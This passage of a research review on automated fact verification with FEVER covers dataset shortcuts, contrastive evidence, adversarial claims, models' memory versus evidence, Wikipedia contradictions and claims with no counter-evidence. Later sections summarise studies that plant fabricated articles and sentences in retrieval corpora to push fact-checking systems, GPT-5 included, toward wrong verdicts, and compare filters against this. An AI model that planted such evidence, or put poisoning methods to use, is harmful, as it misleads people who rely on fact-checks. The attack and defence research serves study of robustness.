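*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) did better with a later method, which trains a second model on claims alone and combines its predictions with the main model's during training. The main model then gains little from learning what the claim-only model can already predict. This added 9.8 points on the symmetric set, for a score of 66.25% according to *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020). That paper's own method replaces the claim-only model with a small, weak model that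 is given both the claim and the evidence, so nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance. It raised BERT's score from 55.13% to 59.95%.

### One claim, two passages

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale using Wikipedia's edit history. Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found 107,056 in which the edit had changed a fact. For each of these, they wrote one claim that the old sentence supported and the new one refuted, and another for which the verdicts were reversed. If an edit only added or removed a fact, they wrote a single claim. Including pairs made from invented edits to FEVER's evidence, the VitaminC dataset has almost 489,000 pairs of claim and passage.

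One of the edits was to a sentence about spaying animals:

| Version | What the sentence gives as the effect on weight | Verdict on "Spayed animals gain weight" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | "spayed animals tend to gain weight" | Supported |
| After the edit | "the superstition that it causes weight gain is not based on fact" | Refuted |

When the same claim is paired with two passages that require opposite verdicts, a system that guesses from the claim will give the same answer both times and get one wrong. So will a system that relies on stored knowledge about spaying, even if that knowledge is accurate. Only a system that reads the passage can get both right. The passage alone isn't enough to determine the verdict either, because the second claim, that the weight gain is a superstitious myth, reverses both labels.

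The annotators also avoided repeating exact figures, since a claim that shares a number with its passage is more likely to be supported. For example, they would write that a country had "more than" some round number of COVID-19 cases, so a system has to compare that number with the figure in the passage.

A small ALBERT classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of the cases where a new passage called for a different one. Adding VitaminC to its training data raised this to 86%. For the larger ALBERT-xlarge, the same addition raised the figure from 65% to 91%, while accuracy on FEVER itself barely changed, from 96.5% to 96.1%. A system can therefore follow the evidence much more closely without scoring higher on FEVER's own test.

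The larger classifier also scored 87.1% on the symmetric set with FEVER training alone, far above BERT's 58.3% two years earlier. The two papers may not have scored exactly the same pairs, but better language models had probably removed much of the problem. VitaminC raised the score to 94.8%.

Pairing claims doesn't remove every shortcut. In a 2026 contest on checking scientific claims against tables and figures, the order of the claims' ID numbers helped predict their labels. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a team that submitted one run using this shortcut, which it openly disclosed, alongside its genuine entries. The team's best model without the shortcut, Claude Fable 5, had an F1 score of 86.3 on individual claims and 74.4% accuracy on pairs.

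### FEVER 2.0

The organisers of FEVER also looked for weaknesses by inviting teams to attack each other's systems. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes the contest's three phases. Teams first built systems with the original dataset. Attackers then wrote up to 1,000 new claims each, with equal numbers of the three labels, and tested small batches on the systems. Finally, teams could use half of the accepted claims to repair their systems, and the organisers kept the other half for testing.

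An attack could easily "succeed" with a claim that was ungrammatical or wrongly labelled. The organisers therefore checked the claims by hand and gave less weight to attackers who submitted more faulty ones. Between 65% and 85% of the claims from the qualifying teams were correct.

All eight systems lost between 16 and 38 points. The system with the highest FEVER score fell from 68.46% on the original test to 35.82% on the new claims. The most resilient system scored 37.31%, although its original score of 57.36% was the second lowest. These are average results for the eight systems on some of the main kinds of claim:

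| Kind of claim | Number of claims | Right verdict | Right verdict with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines facts from several pages | 130 | 51.6% | 31.5% |
| Gives a date in another form | 94 | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| Replaces words with related ones | 71 | 29.1% | 28.9% |
| Compares the sizes of regions | 38 | 16.1% | 0% |
| Compares dates from several pages | 24 | 24.5% | 8.3% |

The date claims are the clearest sign of shallow reading. Changing "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005" keeps the meaning the same, but on claims reworded this way the systems did about as well as random guessing among three labels. On claims that combine information from several pages, a fifth of the verdicts were correct but lacked a complete set of evidence.

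Poor reading does not explain all of the losses. In *DeSePtion* (2020), Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, who wrote many of these claims, give the example of a claim that the Indiana Territory's first governor was still alive when the territory became a state. A system has to identify the governor as William Henry Harrison, then compare the year he died, 1841, with the year Indiana became a state, 1816. Their earlier system found all the evidence for 86% of FEVER claims that needed one sentence of evidence, but for only 17% of those that needed two.

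Supplying the correct evidence makes it possible to test how well a model reads evidence separately from how well it finds it. Given the correct sentences, ALBERT-xlarge was right on 72.6% of FEVER 2.0's supported and refuted claims, compared with 96.5% on FEVER, so reading was a large part of the difficulty. Adding VitaminC's contrasting passages to the training data raised accuracy on the FEVER 2.0 claims to 80.9%, recovering about a third of the loss.

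Hidey and colleagues, the only team to enter the contest's repair phase, added rules for date arithmetic and a component to find linked pages. Their score rose from 32.92% to 36.61% on the new claims and by 1.72 points to 68.80% on the original test. The repaired system still scored 32 points lower on the new claims than on the original test, even though the team had written some of the new claims.

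### Verdicts from memory

Newer language models can often judge a claim without evidence because they have learned so much of Wikipedia's content. In *ContextClaim*, Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on FEVER's supported and refuted claims. It scored 88.70% from the claim alone and 89.34% when also given a summary of Wikipedia articles about the people and things in the claim. Its claim-only score is almost ten points above RoBERTa's, even though RoBERTa had been trained on FEVER's cues.

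The summaries provided background information and weren't chosen by searching for the decisive sentence, so a better search might have helped more. But Pavlíček and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues' similar finding that an agent that searched the web improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER claims. FEVER's claims are mostly about popular subjects, which models are most likely to remember.

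A model's memory is less useful for obscure facts. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tested Phi-4-mini, a small model, on nine datasets. On simple claims about cities, it scored 96 out of 100 from memory and 95 with retrieval. On claims about less popular subjects, it scored 63 from memory and 78 with retrieval.

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on HoVer and FEVEROUS, two successors to FEVER with longer claims. The models judged each claim first without evidence and then with the annotated evidence. The strongest, Qwen3-32B, got 64% of verdicts right on both datasets without evidence. The evidence raised its accuracy to 82% on FEVEROUS, but only to 65% on HoVer, where claims need evidence from several articles.

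When given no evidence, some of these models treated unfamiliar claims as false. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 91% of the false FEVEROUS claims as refuted, but also 66% of the true ones. FEVER's rules forbid the closed-world assumption that a claim is false if the corpus doesn't support it. Here the same assumption is applied to the model's memory instead of the corpus.

For a stronger model, the best comparison comes from a different benchmark. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, left out FEVER because of its size, but tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. They used the same prompt with three kinds of evidence:

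| Evidence supplied | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.0% |
| Passages retrieved with TF-IDF | 38.1% |
| Annotated evidence | 87.3% |

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because nearly 60% of AVeriTeC's training claims are refuted and a system could score about that much by always answering "refuted". Still, the annotated evidence added only six points. The model scored much lower with poor evidence than with none, which Usmanova and colleagues take as proof that retrieval is the bottleneck. A likely reason for the drop is that the model answered "not enough evidence" when the passages didn't settle the claim. If so, it was following the evidence as instructed, and lost points for setting aside answers it could have given from memory.

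### Facts remembered and tests remembered

A model may know from general knowledge that Tim Roth is English, but it may also have seen FEVER's training and development claims, which have been public, with their labels, since 2018. Bernardelle and colleagues used development sets where they could to reduce this risk, but they note that the benchmarks are older than any instruction-tuned model and that leakage is hard to identify or measure.

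Results on another benchmark suggest that memorisation is a real risk. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six leading models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. A test for memorised questions flagged 72.5% of the sample on average. When the researchers reworded questions indirectly, average accuracy fell by 20 percentage points in law and ethics. FEVER's labels may be harder to memorise than exam questions because there are far more of them. Even so, a high score on its public claims is weak evidence that a system can check new ones.

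Memory also goes out of date. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title," which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. A system that consults her updated page should change its verdict, but one that relies on memory may not settle on one answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that language models may go on accepting an old answer as true after learning the new one. Leading commercial models showed the same pattern, and more reasoning did not appear to remove it.

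### When the evidence contradicts the memory

A FEVER system should follow the corpus even when it contradicts the system's memory, although this leaves the system exposed to false documents planted in the corpus. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that whether a model follows its memory or contrary evidence depends strongly on whether that evidence is presented coherently.

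*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) tested this on FEVER by keeping the claim fixed and swapping the evidence. When the part of the model that predicted the label could use only the evidence, the model gave the verdict that matched the new evidence about 46% of the time and kept the original verdict about 23% of the time. Versions that could use the claim were much better at predicting FEVER's labels (about 84% against 44%), but they kept the original verdict more often after the swap. These were research models trained for the experiment, and larger general-purpose models may behave differently.

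Recent models seem to have little trouble accepting false information in a related task. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, some deliberately false, into text. With Kimi K3 as judge, the texts based on false facts scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those based on true ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as judge, the difference was three to four times as large, which would still be small. However, restating a false fact is easier than using it to refute a claim that the model learned as true in training.

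Models can also fail to use evidence because it is hard to find in a long prompt. Bernardelle and colleagues placed FEVEROUS evidence at different points in unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. Qwen2.5-7B was right 82% of the time with the evidence alone, 62% with no evidence, and 52% with the evidence in the middle of a 16,000-token prompt. Qwen3-32B was right at least 75% of the time with the evidence in the middle, at every prompt length.

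A system can try to enforce reliance on evidence with rules. Pavlíček and colleagues accept a verdict of supported or refuted only if the model has also marked at least one passage as evidence for that verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. This blocks answers that come purely from memory, but it also blocks some correct ones. In tests with small stores of annotated evidence, their system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer. It had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model had given no definite verdict in 15 of those 33 cases, and the rules had overturned a definite verdict in the other 18.

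One of the overturned verdicts was on a FEVER claim that Labor Day is "incapable" of honouring workers' contributions. The system retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours them. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the claim was refuted. It also marked the sentence as refuting, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because there was no supporting passage, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information". A claim-only classifier trained on FEVER would probably have got this claim right, because "incapable" is among the strongest cues for "refuted".

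## How far can Wikipedia be trusted to settle a claim?

A system that follows its evidence closely will repeat the evidence's mistakes. FEVER's rules allow this, but they assume that Wikipedia is consistent, and Thorne and colleagues found early on that it sometimes isn't. In five of the 961 failures they examined by hand, their system had found evidence that contradicted the annotators' evidence. Some of these cases came from confused names and others from real disagreements within Wikipedia. For example, one page ranked Pakistan's GDP 41st in the world, and another ranked it 42nd.

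One Wikipedia page supports the claim that Pakistan has the 41st largest GDP, and another refutes it. FEVER has no label for conflicting evidence. The official verdict depends on which page the annotator read, and a system that finds only the other page gets no credit.

Five cases in 961 don't reliably show how common the problem is, because nobody was looking for contradictions and the system used at most five sentences per claim.

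### How often do Wikipedia's articles contradict each other?

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, made the first systematic estimate of inconsistency in Wikipedia. They call a fact inconsistent if any set of documents in the corpus refutes it. Checking for this resembles FEVER's task, but a fact-verification system can stop searching when it finds a passage that settles the claim. To show that a fact is consistent, a system would have to rule out a contradiction anywhere in the corpus.

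An example from FEVEROUS illustrates the difference. A Wikipedia passage supports the claim that François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. But a Wikipedia table of the dukes wrongly dates the title's creation to 1492. A system that finds the passage first will return "supported" and has no reason to keep searching, while a system that finds the table first has grounds to return "refuted". Both systems have followed the rules, but the first outcome is more likely because retrievers favour text that resembles the claim.

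Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE to find such cases. It is a language-model agent that alternates between searching for evidence and judging it, so each judgement can guide the next search. It can also look up how similarly named people or things differ, and get explanations of specialist terms, such as the tie-break rules in tennis. It then scores how likely the fact is to be inconsistent, from 0 to 1, and a person makes the final decision.

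They ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. It flagged 44, and human reviewers confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The margin of error at 99% confidence is

2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967 / 700) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

so the true share of facts that CLAIRE and its reviewers would identify is probably between 1.6% and 5.0%. For the whole English Wikipedia, that would be between 38 million and 122 million facts.

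The same method showed that 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" in FEVEROUS conflict with something else in Wikipedia, so their label depends on which page supplies the evidence. The rate may be higher just because the claims are longer. If each fact has a 3.3% chance of being contradicted, a claim that combines two independent facts has a 6.5% chance.

Semnani and colleagues also used CLAIRE to build a test set, WikiCollide, with 955 facts from some of Wikipedia's most important articles. Reviewers found that 331 of them were inconsistent. (That share, 35%, says nothing about Wikipedia as a whole, because a filter had first selected facts likely to have contradictions.) More than half of the contradictions involved numbers:

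| Kind of contradiction | Share |
|---|---|
| Number differs by one unit, such as one year | 23.0% |
| Number differs by more | 31.7% |
| Logical conflict | 17.5% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Identity of a person, organisation or place | 6.0% |
| Category | 2.1% |
| Location | 1.2% |

Some inconsistencies between Wikipedia articles take arithmetic to detect. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gave his date of birth as February 1902, which would make him 34. Other inconsistencies only show up when several passages are compared. One article dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second identified the sentence as one from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dated that inscription to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century.

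### What the 3.3% leaves out

The estimate is a lower bound, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. It also depends on what reviewers count as a contradiction, and a stricter standard would produce a higher rate. For example, one article equated a five-cent subway fare in 1904 with $2 in 2023, and another equated it with $1.70. Reviewers did not count this as a contradiction, because the $2 could be a rounded figure.

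The figure from Semnani and colleagues counts contradicted facts, so it doesn't estimate how many facts are false. When two passages conflict, both count as contradicted, though one may well be right. An error that appears on only one page doesn't count if nothing elsewhere contradicts it. They also did not measure FEVER itself, whose corpus contains only the opening sections of articles and so offers fewer chances for a conflict.

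History has the highest reported figure, at 17.7%, and mathematics a much lower one, at 5.6%. These are probably each subject's share of the problems found, since an appendix describes them as a distribution and they can't easily be rates of contradiction when the overall rate is 3.3%.

Software can't yet remove the contradictions without help. On WikiCollide's test portion, CLAIRE with GPT-4o had an AUROC of 75.1%. Given one inconsistent and one consistent fact picked at random, it would give the inconsistent one the higher score about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the systems in the study often treated different people with the same name as one person, and so reported conflicts that didn't exist. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may do better.

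CLAIRE was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies with it and 30 minutes without it, using any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE.

### How well do the articles match their sources?

A statement with no traceable source is harder to assess than a contradiction, which a reader can see by comparing the two pages. Wikipedia's guidelines require citations for quotations, statistics and similar material in the body of an article. Introductions often have none because the body is expected to cover the same points and cite sources for them. FEVER uses only the introductions, so its evidence often comes from sentences without citations of their own.

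Walden and colleagues checked whether that arrangement works in 1,485 biographies. They had GPT-4o-mini compare statements in the introductions with the rest of the article, and statements in the body with the web pages cited for them. The body did not support 19.3% of the statements in introductions, and the cited pages did not support 26.5% of the statements in the body. Readers could not trace 82% of the introductory statements to an outside source, because the relevant sentences in the body had no citations.

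Many of these gaps have harmless causes. Introductions often give dates and places of birth and death that appear nowhere else in the article. Many articles rely heavily on books and paywalled publications, which the study could not check. Writers also often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover everything in it. An unsupported statement may therefore still be true, but a reader with a web browser would struggle to confirm it.

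The model's judgements are also uncertain. In a trial on 160 statements, it agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately. Walden and colleagues chose biographies because they tend to contain more straightforward facts than other Wikipedia articles, so biographies may not be typical of Wikipedia.

### How much does Wikipedia leave out?

An accurate corpus can still have no evidence about a true claim. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measure of this. The paper compares methods of training language models to make fewer factual errors, using a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote biographies, and a program split these into claims and checked each one against web search results. For 489 of the biographies, the researchers repeated the check using the subject's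 Wikipedia article.

Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported. Nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web. For the model before the special training, the number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 with web search to 5.5 with Wikipedia.

Under FEVER's rules, most of the other three fifths would be labelled "not enough information". That label correctly describes the corpus, but a reader could easily mistake it for doubt about the claim. The choice of evidence also changed which models looked best. Models trained with two of the methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, had a lower share of supported claims than the original model with evidence from the web but a higher share with evidence from Wikipedia.

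The two-fifths figure probably makes Wikipedia look worse than it is. Amatya and colleagues searched only the article about the person, in a copy from 2023, and other articles may have contained the missing facts. Some claims also had little to do with the person. One biography of a garden designer was padded with general remarks about what garden designers do, which a web search can confirm but a Wikipedia article about one designer has no reason to include. Such claims made up about one in nine of the original model's web-supported claims, so they explain only a small part of the difference.

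A program produced the verdicts. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the program's Wikipedia verdicts matched theirs in 78% of the cases where the two agreed.

### What happens when the snapshot gets old?

Wikipedia's editors fix contradictions and fill gaps, but those corrections never reach a benchmark's frozen copy. Semnani and colleagues examined an earlier dataset of contradictions tagged by editors and found that many had since been resolved. Benchmarks freeze the corpus anyway so that every system searches the same text and scores from different years are comparable.

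FEVER's snapshot of Wikipedia is from June 2017. Its age hardly matters for a claim about where Mozart was born, but nothing in it can refute the claim that Simona Halep has never won Wimbledon, because she won in 2019. A system that used a current copy could refute the claim, but would be marked wrong if the benchmark's label still reflected 2017.

Rankings are especially likely to change. FEVER includes the claim that Pakistan's economy is the 32nd largest by nominal GDP and labels it refuted. The claim gives no year, so the label is based on the figures in the 2017 copy of Wikipedia that FEVER uses. If Pakistan rose to 32nd place, the claim would become true, but the label would still be correct according to that copy.

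*Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (2024) reproduces five attempts by GPT-4 to check this claim from memory. All five reach the official verdict, "refuted". But four give Pakistan's rank for 2021, as 24th, 42nd, 42nd and 44th, so at least two must be wrong if they refer to the same ranking. Any rank other than 32nd leads to "refuted", so the correct label is only weak evidence that GPT-4 had the right rank or the right year.

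Some contradictions may also arise because pages use figures from different years. Thorne and colleagues don't explain why one page ranked Pakistan 41st and the other 42nd, but both could be correct if the rankings came from different years. CLAIRE sometimes wrongly flagged a conflict between facts that described different periods because neither gave a date.

Adding dates to claims and evidence would prevent many of these errors. A later year's ranking wouldn't change whether "Pakistan had the 41st largest GDP in 2016" is true, although economists may revise the 2016 figures. Anyone who replaced the old Wikipedia snapshot with a new one would also have to recheck the labels of more than 185,000 claims.

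### What if someone plants false evidence?

People also edit Wikipedia deliberately to influence its readers. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, cite two documented cases. Nationalist bias affected the Croatian edition for at least ten years, and employees of a medical device company edited articles to make treatments that used its product look better.

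Du and colleagues tested how FEVER systems would be affected if such material were common. They used Grover, an early language model trained on news, to write false articles related to FEVER claims, and gave three leading systems access to these alongside the real Wikipedia text. In a separate test, they inserted false sentences into existing articles. Both experiments used copies of the data and did not change Wikipedia itself.

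They used only claims whose right verdict was "refuted" or "not enough information". The share of correct verdicts fell sharply:

| Evidence collection | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia text | 73.1% | 70.8% | 75.9% |
| False articles added, at most one false sentence per claim | 34.8% | 34.1% | 60.9% |
| False articles added, no such limit | 28.6% | 29.0% | 51.9% |
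| False sentences added to real articles | 32.6% | 37.2% | 52.7% |

Most of the verdicts that changed became "supported". A single false sentence was enough to cause most of the performance loss in CorefBERT and KGAT. Using random Wikipedia sentences in place of the false ones caused a much smaller loss, so the systems were affected by the content of the false sentences as well as by the absence of the evidence they displaced.

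Accuracy fell most on claims labelled "not enough information". MLA's accuracy dropped from 73.1% to 31.9% on these claims, but only from 78.7% to 71.8% on refuted claims. A refuted claim has genuine evidence against it that can counter the false text. If the corpus has nothing on the subject, the false text is the only evidence. Gaps in a corpus therefore make a system easier to mislead, even when everything already in the corpus is accurate.

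People did not reliably notice the false material either. Workers who read a mix of real and generated sentences identified only 23.6% of the generated ones.

These results describe a severe case. Grover received the exact claim that the system would later check, and in about 20% of cases it copied the claim into its article. Du and colleagues also assumed that the false articles would appear in search results for the people or things they mentioned. When they instead added 74 million pieces of ordinary online news to the collection, accuracy fell by only about three or four points. But few people spread falsehoods about the subjects of FEVER claims, so the loss could be larger for contested topics.

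### Are newer systems harder to mislead?

More capable models can still accept false evidence. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested whether GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, could recognise misinformation. On the hardest set of claims, it succeeded 95.3% of the time without fabricated evidence and 38.8% of the time with it. By the fifth round of fabrication, its success rate was 24.6%. Even on the easiest claims, the rate fell from 99.6% to 76.6% in the first round. These drops are much larger than the small differences found when models only had to turn false facts into text.

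*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that planted evidence can also mislead systems that break a claim into parts and check each part separately.

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (November 2026) compared several defences in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*. They added fluent but false sentences to two collections of web reports, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW (3.1% of the text in one and 7.4% in the other). They then trained a classifier on the retrieved evidence, with and without a filter to remove suspicious passages.

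Their own filter, GLAD, starts with the 20 passages that the retriever ranks highest. It measures how closely each passage resembles the other 19:

coherence of passage i = (1/19) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Here v is a passage's embedding, and the sum runs over the other passages. GLAD also groups the passages by vocabulary and treats those far from the largest group as suspicious. It gives the two measures equal weight and discards the ten most suspicious passages. The table shows average F1 scores over five training runs, where 1 would be perfect:

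| Collection and retriever | No false text | False text, no filter | RAGDefender | TrustRAG | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.545 | 0.570 |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.201 | 0.236 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.226 | 0.239 |

The false text halved the scores on LIAR-RAW, which has six possible verdicts, but had much less effect on RAWFC, which has three. GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the loss on LIAR-RAW. RAGDefender helped little. Its creators reported that it detected 94% of planted passages in tests with less natural text, but it detected only 27% to 38% of the fluent sentences in this study. A defence's high detection rate may therefore apply only to the type of false text in the original test.

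GLAD's vocabulary measure was harmful by itself in some tests because it mostly removed genuine evidence. It helped only when combined with the other measure. GLAD did not consistently change accuracy on collections without false text, so an operator who doesn't know whether someone has planted false text could leave it on.

Qazi and colleagues contaminated the training evidence but left the test evidence clean, so their experiment measured how false text damages what a classifier learns. It did not test whether GLAD would protect a trained system from a false passage in its search results, the situation Du and colleagues studied. The false sentences also all came from a single language model, which had no information about the filter.

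Discarding the passages that least resemble the rest assumes that most passages are genuine evidence and that genuine passages resemble each other. When a false claim is popular, the passage that refutes it may stand out and be discarded. GLAD's results on clean data suggest that this was not a common problem in these two collections, but it could be a problem where most of the retrieved text repeats the same error.

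Research on defences also lags well behind research on attacks. Qazi and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 53 attacks on automated fact-checking, fewer than a quarter of which had a corresponding defence. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), another survey, similarly finds that current defences remain insufficient against several kinds of attack on evidence.

### Does the corpus have to be perfect?

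One could reply that a benchmark doesn't need a perfect encyclopedia. FEVER's verdicts describe only what the corpus supports, so the benchmark can still show which system is better at finding and reading evidence, even if the corpus contains errors.

The reply works well for errors that appear consistently throughout the corpus, but less well for contradictions, which make some of the labels arbitrary. The 7.3% rate of contradictions among supported claims in FEVEROUS is large compared with the differences between leading systems. On FEVER, the best system of 2023 was less than one point ahead of its predecessor. The more thorough of two systems can even score lower, because it is more likely to find a contradicting passage that the annotators missed.

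People often rely on imperfect sources, and for most subjects Wikipedia is a reasonable place to start checking a claim. CLAIRE found no confirmed contradiction for about 97% of Wikipedia facts, and a reader who sees the evidence can look further. The argument for relying on Wikipedia is weaker for exact numbers, recent changes and subjects that somebody has a motive to distort, because a verdict based on one passage can be wrong without any visible sign of error.

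### Weighing evidence that conflicts

If the corpus can't be perfect, a system could at least compare the evidence on both sides before it decides. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, describe a method for doing this. A language model decides whether each piece of evidence supports or refutes the claim, then gives it four scores from 0 to 1. These measure how directly it addresses the claim, how well details such as names and dates match, how reliable the source seems, and how much factual content it has. The average is the evidence's quality, q. The system then compares two totals:

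support = Σ q over the supporting evidence

refutation = Σ q over the refuting evidence

The side whose evidence has the higher total quality score wins, and a tie counts as refuted. Suppose one careful report scoring 0.9 refutes a claim, while two vague posts scoring 0.3 each support it. The report wins by 0.9 to 0.6, although a simple count would have favoured the posts. But four such posts would total 1.2, so enough weak evidence can still outweigh one good source. CoVer therefore makes further checks before it accepts a claim. For example, the model must confirm that the supporting evidence establishes the claim independently and doesn't just repeat a rumour or headline.

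To test CoVer, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called ContraNote from Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts and rate each other's notes. One part has 33,686 posts on which users had written conflicting notes. CoVer's accuracy was 86.0%, but 81.5% of the posts are labelled refuted, so always answering "refuted" would do nearly as well. Its balanced accuracy, which gives the two labels equal weight, was 64.5%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. These two figures imply that CoVer was right on about 99% of the refuted posts and 30% of the supported ones.

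CoVer did better on CONFACT, another set of claims with conflicting evidence from the web, with an accuracy of 88% to 89% on two versions. The ContraNote results also need caution because users' ratings of the notes determine the labels, and CoVer is designed to keep such ratings as part of the evidence. If the tests did not remove the ratings, the system had access to some of the answers.

CoVer also returns only "supported" or "refuted", and labels a claim "refuted" when the evidence is insufficient. This suits a system meant to avoid endorsing false posts, but it would break FEVER's rule that a lack of evidence does not refute a claim.

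### Checking the source

Another approach is to find out who published the evidence. A media background check is a short profile of a news outlet that covers its history, owners, political leaning and record of accuracy. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) assembled 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets to test how well language models write such profiles. It compared the models' profiles with those by volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check, an American organisation that rates news outlets.

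The models reproduced few of the facts in the volunteers' profiles. The best, GPT-4o mini, matched 28.3% from memory and 29.9% with access to the documents. With the same access, GPT-5 mini improved from 24.8% to 27.8%. Depending on the model, about 5% to 11% of the facts conflicted with the volunteers' versions. Some of the missing facts may not matter much for judging an outlet, and the volunteers' assessments are open to dispute. Nichols and colleagues tested only the profiles, so it is unclear how much the profiles would improve verdicts.

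Background checks on publishers are more useful for web evidence than for FEVER. They can help a system choose between a newspaper with a good record and a site that often publishes false stories. The two pages that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st and 42nd are both from Wikipedia, so checking the publisher can't help a system choose between them. It would have to compare the pages' sources and the dates of the figures they cite.

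When that doesn't settle the matter, the system could show the reader both passages. AVeriTeC, the benchmark of real-world claims, has a label for conflicting evidence, but none of FEVER's three verdicts covers it. But to report conflicts, the system must keep searching after it has found an answer, and some of the conflicts it reports will be false alarms. In the sample of 700 facts, reviewers rejected 21 of CLAIRE's 44 warnings.

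## Why do many real false claims have no evidence against them?

A system can weigh evidence against a claim only if someone has published that evidence. Someone has usually published evidence against FEVER's false claims. For example, the claim "Telemundo is an English-language television network" contradicts Wikipedia's article on Telemundo and contains the article's title.

Glockner and colleagues discuss a false claim from a December 2021 Facebook post: "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine." If it were true, they argue, credible sources would probably report it. Because it was false, there was no event to report, and nobody had published a denial before fact-checkers took up the claim. Until then, even a better retriever would have found no document refuting it.

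Many false claims are thought to have no evidence against them. Rumours spread well when many people want to know something that credible sources haven't covered, and that lack of coverage also leaves a fact-checking system with no evidence to retrieve.

### Evidence against a claim and evidence against its source

Fact-checkers can refute some false claims without knowing who made them or why. For example, official statistics contradict the claim that Americans with the lowest incomes made the biggest gains in the 1980s. Glockner and colleagues use the term "global counter-evidence" for evidence that makes a claim impossible or untenable, whatever the claimant based it on.

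Local counter-evidence refutes a claim only through the source or reasoning behind it. Glockner and colleagues list a separate strategy for claims from sources that aren't credible, such as satire. Both strategies depend on knowing where the claim came from. In these examples from their paper, the tax and protest claims call for local counter-evidence, while the Obama claim comes from a source that isn't credible:

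| Claim | Basis for the claim | What the fact-checkers found |
|---|---|---|
| The Biden administration will begin "spying" on bank and cash app accounts in 2022. | Tax legislation | The legislation doesn't support the claim. |
| The Barcelona terrorist is a cousin of Barack Obama. | An article | The article was satire. |
| People in Holland are protesting against COVID-19 measures. | A real protest | The protest was about gas extraction. |

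The tax legislation doesn't state that the government won't spy on anyone's account, so someone who didn't know where the claim came from would have no reason to treat the legislation as evidence against it. Once a fact-checker knows that the claimant relied on the legislation, they can show readers that it doesn't support the claim.

Glockner and colleagues call this knowledge the source guarantee, meaning the assurance that a piece of evidence either is the claimant's reason for the claim or refers to that reason. To get it, a fact-checker needs the claim's original context, such as the post, its author and date, any links or pictures, and sometimes earlier versions on other platforms. They call this requirement context availability. Journalists start with this context, but FEVER's claims come with none of it. One handbook that Glockner and colleagues cite treats the question "How do you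 know that?" as central to verification.

The source guarantee also changes what the evidence has to show:

- Without the guarantee, evidence refutes a claim only if the two cannot both be true.
- With the guarantee, it is enough that the evidence doesn't support the claim, or that it isn't credible.

The lower standard has a weakness, because people sometimes reach true conclusions for bad reasons. Tracing the Obama claim to a satirical article doesn't prove that the two men were unrelated. But it removes the only known reason to believe they were related, and the chance that any particular terrorist is a president's cousin is tiny. The spying claim is harder to dismiss, because governments do sometimes monitor bank accounts, and even if a tax law doesn't provide for this, another programme might.

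### Why the texts alone cannot supply the link

A system that has only the text of the claim and a collection of documents runs into a circle. For the Dutch protest, it goes like this:

1. The system finds a news report about a protest in the Netherlands against gas extraction.
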